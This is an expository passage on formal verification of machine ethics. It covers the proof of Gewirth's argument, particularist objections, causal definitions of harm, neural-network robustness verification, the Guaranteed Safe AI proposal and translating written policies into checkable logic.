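The interference axiom is doubtful for a different reason. If an incurable illness makes someone's well-being impossible, the axiom implies that some individual is interfering with it, even if nobody has done anything. The illness might count as that individual, but a right is supposed to impose duties on others, and an illness has no duties. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller could not determine whether the proof would still work with a weaker version of this axiom.

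### Objections to the step from needs to rights

The philosopher Bernard Williams accepted the step from one agent's right to everyone's, but not the earlier step from needing freedom to having a right to it. Deryck Beyleveld, in *Williams’ False Dilemma*, sets out three objections that Williams made, using two agents called Albert and Brenda:

- Albert's need for freedom gives him a reason to oppose interference, and Brenda's need gives her a parallel reason. But her reason isn't in itself a reason for Albert to do anything.
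- Albert also wants others not to interfere with his particular projects. If wanting this were enough for a right, he would have a right to succeed at whatever he happened to be doing.
- Albert can want others to leave him alone without believing in any rule that requires or forbids them to.

The formal proof largely avoids the objection about projects, because its axiom covers only goods that are necessary for an agent, and Albert's plan to climb a mountain isn't one. The other two objections apply directly to that axiom. Someone who agrees with Williams can accept that Brenda's freedom is necessarily good for her and still deny that this creates an "ought" for Albert.

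Alasdair MacIntyre objected to the same step. He argued that claiming a right makes sense only in a society that already has rules about rights, whereas people have needs in every society.

Beyleveld replies that Albert can't think of himself as a particular agent without thinking of himself as an agent. Any commitment he has simply because he is an agent therefore binds him as Albert too. Brenda's commitment to defend her freedom has the same basis, so Beyleveld concludes that both commitments bind both of them. Williams could agree that the basis is the same and still deny that it gives Albert a reason to act for Brenda's sake.

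Defenders have also complained that critics attack an argument Gewirth didn't make. *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights* argues that both MacIntyre and Williams misrepresent him. But Gewirth's argument has persuaded few philosophers. Beyleveld (2012) acknowledges in *The principle of generic consistency as the supreme principle of human rights* that Gewirth's claim has met "widespread scepticism".

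### What a valid argument adds when people dispute its premises

Before the Isabelle proof, a critic could suspect that Gewirth's argument contained a fallacy. Now anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of the listed axioms or the way those axioms translate Gewirth's ideas, which makes the disagreement narrower and easier to discuss.

Defenders can also use the proof to look for weaker premises that still prove the conclusion. *Theory GewirthArgument* describes its axiom about necessary goods as the weakest its authors had found for this purpose. An axiom covering everything anyone regards as good would also work, but far fewer people would accept it.

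A valid argument supports its conclusion only as far as its premises are credible. Suppose someone is certain of all the axioms except four, and thinks each of those four is 90% likely to be true. The chance that at least one of them is false is then at most 40%, so the conclusion must be at least 60% likely. If they think each is only 75% likely, that minimum falls to zero. Checking the proof again, or with a better prover, would not change these numbers.

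In 2014 Kornai proposed using Gewirth's principle to constrain artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Under his proposal, a machine that recognised itself and humans as agents would have to respect human rights or contradict itself. But a machine could ignore human rights without contradiction if it didn't accept the axiom about necessary goods. Even if it accepted the axiom, it might act against its own conclusions, as people often do. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call their work a first step towards assessing Kornai's proposal and say the work's value doesn't depend on whether he is right.

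### Whether morality fits into rules

If Gewirth's argument is sound, it would give a specification a single supreme principle to start from. The philosophers John McDowell and Jonathan Dancy doubt that any finite list of exceptionless rules could capture morality.

McDowell argues in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that a good person sees what a situation requires without deducing it from rules. However carefully someone writes down a moral code, applying it mechanically will sometimes give an answer that a good person can see is wrong.

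*Virtue and reason III* (2019), a course handout, explains John McDowell's argument from hard cases. People who disagree about a hard case eventually run out of arguments, and one of them says, "You just don't see it." According to the argument, if moral reasoning were deduction from principles, the case would have an answer they were just not clever enough to work out, so it would not really be hard. But deduction can be harder than this assumes. Finding out what a few simple axioms imply can take centuries, as it did with Fermat's Last Theorem.

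Dancy's position, known as moral particularism, relies on a claim that *Particularism in Ethics* calls reason holism. According to reason holism, a fact that is a reason for an action in one context may be no reason for it in another, or even a reason against it. For example, a patient's request for more morphine is usually a reason to give it, but it may be a reason not to if the patient is recovering from a morphine addiction.

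Defenders of principles reply that such cases show only that a rule needs more detail. Väyrynen's example, in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism*, is the rule against hurting others, which needs an exception for self-defence. The morphine rule could likewise have an exception for patients recovering from addiction, so holism alone doesn't rule out principles. A particularist will answer that the exception has exceptions too, for instance if the patient is dying, and that the list never ends.

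Another motive for particularism, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, is that philosophers have searched for true moral principles throughout history without reaching wide agreement on any. This is weak evidence that there are none, since people can also fail to agree on principles that exist. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge treat principles as an ideal that moral thinkers should work towards, in a book that Schroeder (2007) reviews in *A Matter of Principle*.

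In one sense, finitely many rules are always enough for a machine, because it can receive only finitely many different inputs of a given length, and a table could list what to do for each. But the table would be far too long to write, and someone would have to judge every case. Two situations that need different responses might also produce the same input. The practical question is whether rules short enough for people to write and check can give acceptable answers in the situations a machine will meet.

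### What each view implies for a specification

If the defenders of principles are right, engineers can hope to improve an ethical specification until it is correct. The smart home's failure would then be an ordinary bug, which engineers could fix by finding the missing exception, adding it and proving again that the machine follows the specification.

If McDowell is right, some faults will always remain, and a proof that a machine follows its code in every situation is also a proof that it will sometimes do wrong. A hospital could respond by limiting the situations its robot faces. "Never unlock the drugs cabinet" isn't a true moral principle, since someone might urgently need an antidote, but it may be a good rule for a robot on a ward where a nurse can always unlock the cabinet. The robot could also hand unusual cases to a person, but it would need a rule for recognising them, and McDowell's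 argument applies to that rule too.

A more cautious version of particularism is easier to reconcile with specification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, there may be some moral principles, but moral thought doesn't depend on them, and they are "at best crutches" that a morally sensitive person would not need. A robot with no moral sensitivity might well need such principles, though they could still lead it into error.

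### Proof and persistent disagreement

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller see no consensus on which moral principles should govern autonomous machines, and doubt whether one is possible. Hume's law, which says that an "ought" can't be derived from an "is", doesn't favour any side. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) describes debates between AI agents with different philosophical positions. Every agent was accused of breaking Hume's law, and the adjudicator upheld the objection in nearly every case. One agent had stated a premise linking "is" to "ought", which made its argument valid, but it lost because it had not defended that premise. Any moral argument will be open to this objection if its opponents can demand a defence of every premise.

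A prover can still show exactly where two sides differ. Suppose some hospital staff want the robot to serve the sickest patient first, and others want it to serve whoever arrived first. The two rules choose the same patient exactly when the sickest patient also arrived first. If no two of the n patients are equally sick, and their order of arrival is unrelated to how sick they are, the chance of this is 1 in n. With five patients waiting, the rules disagree four times out of five.

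A prover can also find what the two rules have in common. Under either rule, changing only a patient's wealth never changes whom the robot serves first. Engineers could prove that the robot has this property before the staff settle their disagreement, and both sides would have reason to want the proof.

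## Harm, perception and learned behaviour

Both groups of hospital staff would probably also agree that the robot must not harm patients. An engineer could express this rule using a symbol such as harms(a), meaning "action a harms someone". A theorem prover can derive consequences from formulas containing the symbol, but nothing in the prover connects it with injury or distress. People have to make that connection, either by defining harm or by building software that recognises it.

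### The word "harm" in a proof

Suppose a robot chooses from a list of possible actions like this:

```
pick([a])        =  a
pick(a :: rest)  =  pick(rest)    if harms(a)
                    a             otherwise
```

The engineer wants to prove that if at least one action on the list is harmless, pick returns a harmless action. The proof is by induction. If the list has only one action, that action is the harmless one. If it has more, pick returns the first action if it is harmless. Otherwise the rest of the list contains a harmless action, so pick(rest) is harmless by the induction hypothesis.

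This proof uses no facts about harm. It would work just as well if harms(a) meant that the action's name begins with M. If a programmer mistakenly made the function return "true" for safe actions and "false" for dangerous ones, the theorem would still hold, but the robot would do something dangerous whenever it could.

Formal Raising, Drechsler and Plump's proposal to build ethical checks into an AI system's development, has the same limitation. Their demonstration program describes each possible action with a few true-or-false flags, such as deliberate_lie and endanger_human_life. A table gives each ethical property a priority: 100 for protecting life, 90 for avoiding serious harm, 70 for autonomy, 50 for truthfulness and 40 for privacy. Like the unmanned aircraft's program, this one compares two actions by their most serious violations first. If the actions tie at every priority, it reports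 that the rules don't decide the case. A property can also be strict. An action that violates a strict property loses to any action that violates no strict property, whatever the priorities.

In the main example, an attacker asks where someone is. Telling the truth violates the property about life, and lying violates the one about truthfulness. The two actions first differ at priority 100, which belongs to the property about life, so the program chooses the lie. The ranked principles already imply that lying to save a life is permitted, so nobody had to write an exception for it.

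But the program reaches this answer only because someone has set endanger_human_life to "true" for the honest reply. If the system misclassified the attacker as a worried relative, the flag would be "false", and the program would reveal the person's location. Drechsler and Plump write that the reasoning engine "does not need to know" what words like "truth" and "autonomy" mean. They compare this to hardware verification, where engineers also keep the properties separate from the design.

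In another example from Drechsler and Plump, an assistant can either put misleading emotional pressure on a user or present the facts and leave the decision to the user. The program rejects the pressure because it violates autonomy and the rule against manipulation, but something else has to do the hard part, which is reading the conversation and judging whether it is manipulative. They acknowledge that a mistake there can make a formally correct decision inappropriate. The data structure they print has a flag for autonomy but none for manipulation, so a manipulative message that left the autonomy flag at "false" would look the same to the program as an honest one.

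### Defining harm with causes

A definition of harm could replace some of these flags with a calculation. Philosophers have not agreed on one, and Ben Bradley has called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" that better-behaved notions should replace. A common proposal is that an event harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, try to repair this proposal, partly because autonomous machines cannot rely on an informal understanding of harm.

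Their definition gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 for the person concerned. It also needs a default utility, a level that the person could reasonably expect. An event harms a person if:

1. the person's actual outcome has a lower utility than the default, and
2. the event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

It strictly harms the person if they would also have been at least as well off had the alternative happened.

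A standard example shows why "caused" needs care. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a moment later a cannonball that would have killed him hits his body. He would have died even without the heart attack, so the common proposal implies that the heart attack did him no harm.

Beckers and colleagues describe the case with three equations:

```
heart stops       =  heart attack
cannonball kills  =  cannonball hits, and heart has not stopped
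Batman dies       =  heart stops, or cannonball kills
```

Under the "but-for" test that the smart home used, the heart attack doesn't count as a cause, because without it the cannonball would have killed Batman. The definition of causation that Beckers and colleagues adopt also lets us hold some facts fixed as they actually were. The cannonball didn't kill anyone, so we can hold "cannonball kills" at "false". Batman would then have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death. If the default is that he stays alive, it also harmed him.

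The definition is less successful at distinguishing harm from a failure to help. In one example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. In another, he considers tipping a waiter but keeps the money. Both Robin and the waiter would have been better off if Batman had been more generous, and the equations and utilities can be identical. Yet many Americans would say that he harmed the waiter, who depends on tips, and few people would say that he harmed Robin. Beckers and colleagues get these answers by choosing defaults in which the waiter gets a tip, at least in the United States, but Robin doesn't get golf clubs.

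They regard this flexibility as an advantage because it shows where people disagree. For example, two people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a suffering patient by ending the patient's life may simply have different defaults. But the flexibility also means the definition can't settle such disputes, and custom isn't always a good guide to the default. If a hospital has always left quiet patients waiting for hours, a default based on custom would imply that a robot doesn't harm them by doing the same.

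The verdict can also depend on which alternatives the modeller includes. In another of their examples, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds. Its driver, Bob, is supposed to get 10 seconds' warning before he has to take over, so the car doesn't alert him and steers into a safety fence, injuring him. His utility is 0.5, compared with 0 for hitting the other car and 1 for no injury. If the only alternative is to do nothing, the car harmed Bob but didn't strictly harm him, because his utility would otherwise have been 0. Bob claims that he could have swerved to safety if the car had alerted him. If the model includes that alternative and he is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him.

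Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), use a default action instead of a default utility, though someone has to choose the default in either case. Beckers and colleagues object that, under this definition, a doctor who follows the guidelines would never harm anyone, even if the treatment causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction. According to *Counterfactual harm*, the two definitions are closely related in simple cases, where an event is harmful under the Beckers definition if it is harmful relative to some default action and leaves the person below the default utility.

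Once the default, the utilities and the equations are specified, a computer can decide whether harm occurred. This may take impractically long for a large model, but Beckers and colleagues expect most models to be small enough for a computer to check every possibility. An engineer could write the definition as an ACL2 function and prove that, in a given model, a car never strictly harms anyone. The theorem would apply to a real car only if the car's software correctly detected the stationary vehicle, which usually depends on a neural network.

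### Programs that nobody wrote

A neural network is a program made up of simple arithmetic steps. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and applies a simple function, often one that replaces negative numbers with 0. An automatic process called training adjusts the weights until the network gives good answers on a set of examples.

The proof about insertion sort relied on lemmas about `insert`, a function whose purpose a person could describe. Nobody has written down what each of a network's millions of weights is for, so there are usually no such lemmas to prove.

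Engineers usually have no specification for a whole neural network. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists three things that formal verification needs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to prove. For a network that detects pedestrians, the weights provide the model of the system. The property ought to be that the network reports a pedestrian exactly when the picture shows one. But nobody knows how to write "the picture shows a pedestrian" as a formula about the brightness of pixels, which is why engineers train a network to detect them.

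### Proving that small changes don't matter

Researchers therefore prove properties that they can state. The most common is local robustness. Someone chooses a picture and its correct label, and the verifier tries to prove that the network still gives this label if every pixel value changes by at most a small amount. This is useful because attackers can sometimes make a network give a wrong answer with changes too small for a person to notice.

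A tiny network shows how such a proof works. It has one input, x, and its answer is "pedestrian" if the score is above 0:

```
a      =  max(0, x)
b      =  max(0, x − 1)
score  =  a − b + 0.5
```

The property is that the answer is "pedestrian" for every x from 0 to 2. Over this range, a is between 0 and 2 and b is between 0 and 1, so the score is at least 0 − 1 + 0.5, or −0.5, which is too low to prove the property. This bound is too pessimistic because it combines a = 0, which occurs only when x is 0, with b = 1, which occurs only when x is 2. The verifier can split the range in two. For x from 0 to 1, b is 0, so the score is at least 0.5. For x from 1 to 2, a is at least 1 and b is at most 1, so the score is also at least 0.5. Together, the two cases prove the property for infinitely many inputs.

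The best verifiers run a refined version of this method on graphics processors. An annual competition compares them. In 2025 it had 8 teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The next year it had 13 tools, 30 sets and 3,618 problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), and the largest network had 138 million parameters (weights and other adjustable numbers). The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the contest, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182.

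Vibecheck, the tool in second place, solved 3,108. Two researchers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, so AI has made verifiers, as well as proofs, easier to write. But a verifier can be wrong. One of the leading tools gave 94 incorrect or unsupported answers, and the winner gave one. Ladner and colleagues would like every tool to eventually produce a proof that another program can check. Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the network uses floating-point numbers. A counterexample close to the boundary between two answers can appear or disappear depending on how the computer rounds.

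### How far this is from an ethical property

A robustness theorem covers only one picture and small changes to it. One network in the 2026 competition sorts small photographs into ten categories, such as cats and trucks, and labels 84% of unaltered test pictures correctly. For 66%, the winning tool could prove that the label stays correct if each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, changes by at most 2. A similar network, trained to withstand changes of up to 8, labels only 57% of unaltered pictures correctly, and the tool could prove robustness for 35%.

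Changes that matter on a road, such as a pedestrian taking one step to the left, alter many pixel values by far more than 8. One set of problems in the competition does deal with physical movement. A camera looks at objects in a room, and the verifier has to show that the label stays the same when the camera moves very slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards.

Verifiers can prove more when the inputs are a few measurements with a known physical meaning. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, have five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft, so an engineer can state a requirement about a whole range of flight situations. Another set of problems covers control systems with two to six measurements, where the verifier must show that a safety condition holds in every state within fixed limits. These networks have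 only a few thousand parameters.

The problems closest to ethics concern honesty. European law requires chatbots to disclose that they aren't human when someone asks, so a chatbot has to recognise the question. For this set, researchers collected such questions and generated variations with spelling mistakes, different words or new phrasing. A language model turned each variation into a point with 30 coordinates, and the researchers drew the smallest box around the variations of each question. The verifier has to prove that a small network recognises every point in the box as such a question. The box has more than a billion corners, so testing even those would be slow, and the tools have only 20 seconds per problem.

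Even a successful proof leaves most of the legal duty unverified. Someone may phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box the proof covers, and the box also includes points that don't correspond to any sentence. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the coordinates, or show that the chatbot answers honestly once the network has recognised the question. It also doesn't show that chatbots ought to disclose what they are, which is a premise taken from the law.

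Results for language models themselves are weaker. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to certify that GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, produces the same next word, or piece of a word, when the numbers representing the input text change very slightly. At the main setting, the method certified this for 40% of 50 samples. It relies on a safety margin that the researchers set by experiment, so the certificates aren't strict proofs. Drechsler and Plump think it unrealistic to verify the inside of an arbitrary language model with current techniques, and suggest proving properties of its surroundings instead, such as which tools it can use.

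### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a way to prove limits on what a machine does to people, which a theorem about labels doesn't provide. The approach has three components. A world model describes the AI system's surroundings and the effects of its actions, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee must be quantitative, such as an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

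Suppose a hospital robot needs one second to stop and travels at most 1 metre in that time. In the world model, people move at up to 2 metres per second in any direction, so the gap between the robot and a person can shrink by at most 3 metres while the robot stops. If the robot always starts braking while everyone is more than 3 metres away, it can't hit anyone before it stops. The proof doesn't require predicting where people will go or knowing how the robot's neural network chooses its route, as long as the brakes override the network.

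The world model, however, may be wrong. Fetzer's argument about processors applies even more strongly to a hospital full of people. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) had already noted that engineers verify ordinary software against a known model of the machine, whereas a robot's designers know its environment only partly. A child who runs at 4 metres per second violates the model's assumption about speed. The model is also wrong if the robot's sensors fail to detect a person.

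*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* offers a partial reply. A world model doesn't have to be complete, only detailed enough for the specification. It can also allow for more than will really happen. In the hospital, the engineers could raise the assumed speed to 10 metres per second, but the robot would then stop much more often.

This reply works well for collisions, because there are known limits on how fast people can move, but less well for a system that gives medical or financial advice. According to the proposal, the world model should cover all the future effects that matter to the specification, and the effects of advice depend on what people decide to do with it. People's decisions have no comparable known limit. A model that allowed the person advised to do anything would be cautious enough, but no useful adviser could be proved safe in it.

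A proof that harm is unlikely also depends on the accuracy of the world model. Suppose a verifier proves that, according to the model, the chance of a serious accident is at most one in a million, but the engineers think there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. Without further information, they can conclude only that the chance of an accident is at most about 1%. The proof is still valuable because it shows them that they should spend their time checking the model.

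The British government's research agency ARIA has funded work on these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple launched. The original plan included £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the necessary machine learning, according to the archived call for proposals in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA cancelled this award before choosing a winner. In an interview dated 28 November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that the programme would instead extend its mathematical tools, originally for controlling physical systems, to areas such as software and hardware verification.

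ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes the change to the rapid progress of AI and names cybersecurity as the first main application. Dalrymple has since become a technical adviser to the programme. As of September 2026, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the programme had a budget of £59 million and aimed to have large numbers of AI agents model and verify critical systems. Some of its projects on the theory of world models had closed and others were still running. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* describes an open-source toolkit that would let AI agents produce verified results much faster than people can.

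The change moves the programme towards problems where the world model is easier to get right, because software interacts mostly with other software, whose rules engineers can write down exactly. The change doesn't show that the original proposal was unworkable, and ARIA doesn't give that as the reason.

### Turning written policy into logic

Many rules that machines have to follow already exist as written policies, and language models can translate them into logic. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe a system from Amazon that does this and then checks a chatbot's answers against the result. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, a later version of the paper, give an example about a park:

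- Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season.
- Seniors get a 40% discount but pay a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors can pay up to half of the price with credits, which cost $0.60 for each dollar of value and come in fives. Anyone who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25%.
- A 10% tax applies to what the visitor spends.

A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and a chatbot says no. Without credits, the price is $37.50 less 40%, plus $10, or $32.50 before tax and $35.75 after. With credits, the price before tax is $38.125, but the senior can buy $15 of credit for $9 and pay the other $23.125 in cash. That comes to about $35.34 with tax, so the chatbot was wrong. Two language models that checked its answer accepted it, while Amazon's system found the counterexample.

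The system first uses a language model to turn the policy into variables, such as isLowSeason, and rules that connect them. Later, three language models separately translate each question and answer into logic. If their translations agree, an automatic prover checks whether the answer follows from the rules, and the system marks the answer valid only if it does.

Bayless and colleagues report a "soundness" above 99%, but this isn't soundness in the logical sense. It is the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, so a system that approved nothing would score 100%. In the later version's main test, An and colleagues ran the system 1,689 times:

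| | System approved | System did not approve |
|---|---|---|
| Answer was correct | 169 | 962 |
| Answer was not correct | 10 | 548 |

Soundness was 99.4%, because 10 of the 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals. The system approved 1.8% of the incorrect answers and 14.9% of the correct ones. About one approval in 18 was wrong. An and colleagues consider the many rejections acceptable in regulated industries, where the chatbot can revise its answer or pass the question to a person. The errors come from translation into formulas, since the prover only works out what they imply.

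Nobody had reviewed the translated policies in that test. The system lets subject experts review them, as formulas or as structured English sentences, but doesn't require it. In a small study of an airline's refund policy, the review took several hours. Before the review, the system approved 11 of 44 correct answers and 2 incorrect ones. Afterwards it approved 20 correct answers and no incorrect ones, although the reviewers had seen about two-thirds of the test questions while they worked.

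The review also exposed faults that were easy to miss in the English text. The policy first denies refunds to passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated, but later grants them to some of these passengers, including those the airline refused to let board. A person reads the later sentence as an exception, but the language model translated both as strict rules, which contradict each other when someone is denied boarding. The reviewers also found the policy unclear on whether passengers can claim for a five-hour delay if they still took the flight, a question only the airline can settle.

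People aren't always good at judging what a set of rules allows. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, studied rules about who may use which computer resources. On the hardest task, participants judged a change to the rules correctly 39% of the time, compared with 93% when they had a tool that summarised which requests the rules allow. A similar summary of what an ethical code permits might help its reviewers.

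Refund policies are relatively easy to translate because their terms refer to things that a company records, such as whether a flight operated. Laws about behaviour are often vaguer. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which translates English requirements into temporal logic, reaches 96% and 100% accuracy on two strict sets of test sentences. With driving law, it was limited mainly by a lack of symbols for the basic facts that the law mentions. A translator could easily add a symbol by turning "drive with consideration for others" into a variable called considerate, which a prover would treat just like isLowSeason. But the park can look up the season on a calendar, whereas a person or another AI system would have to judge whether each manoeuvre was considerate.
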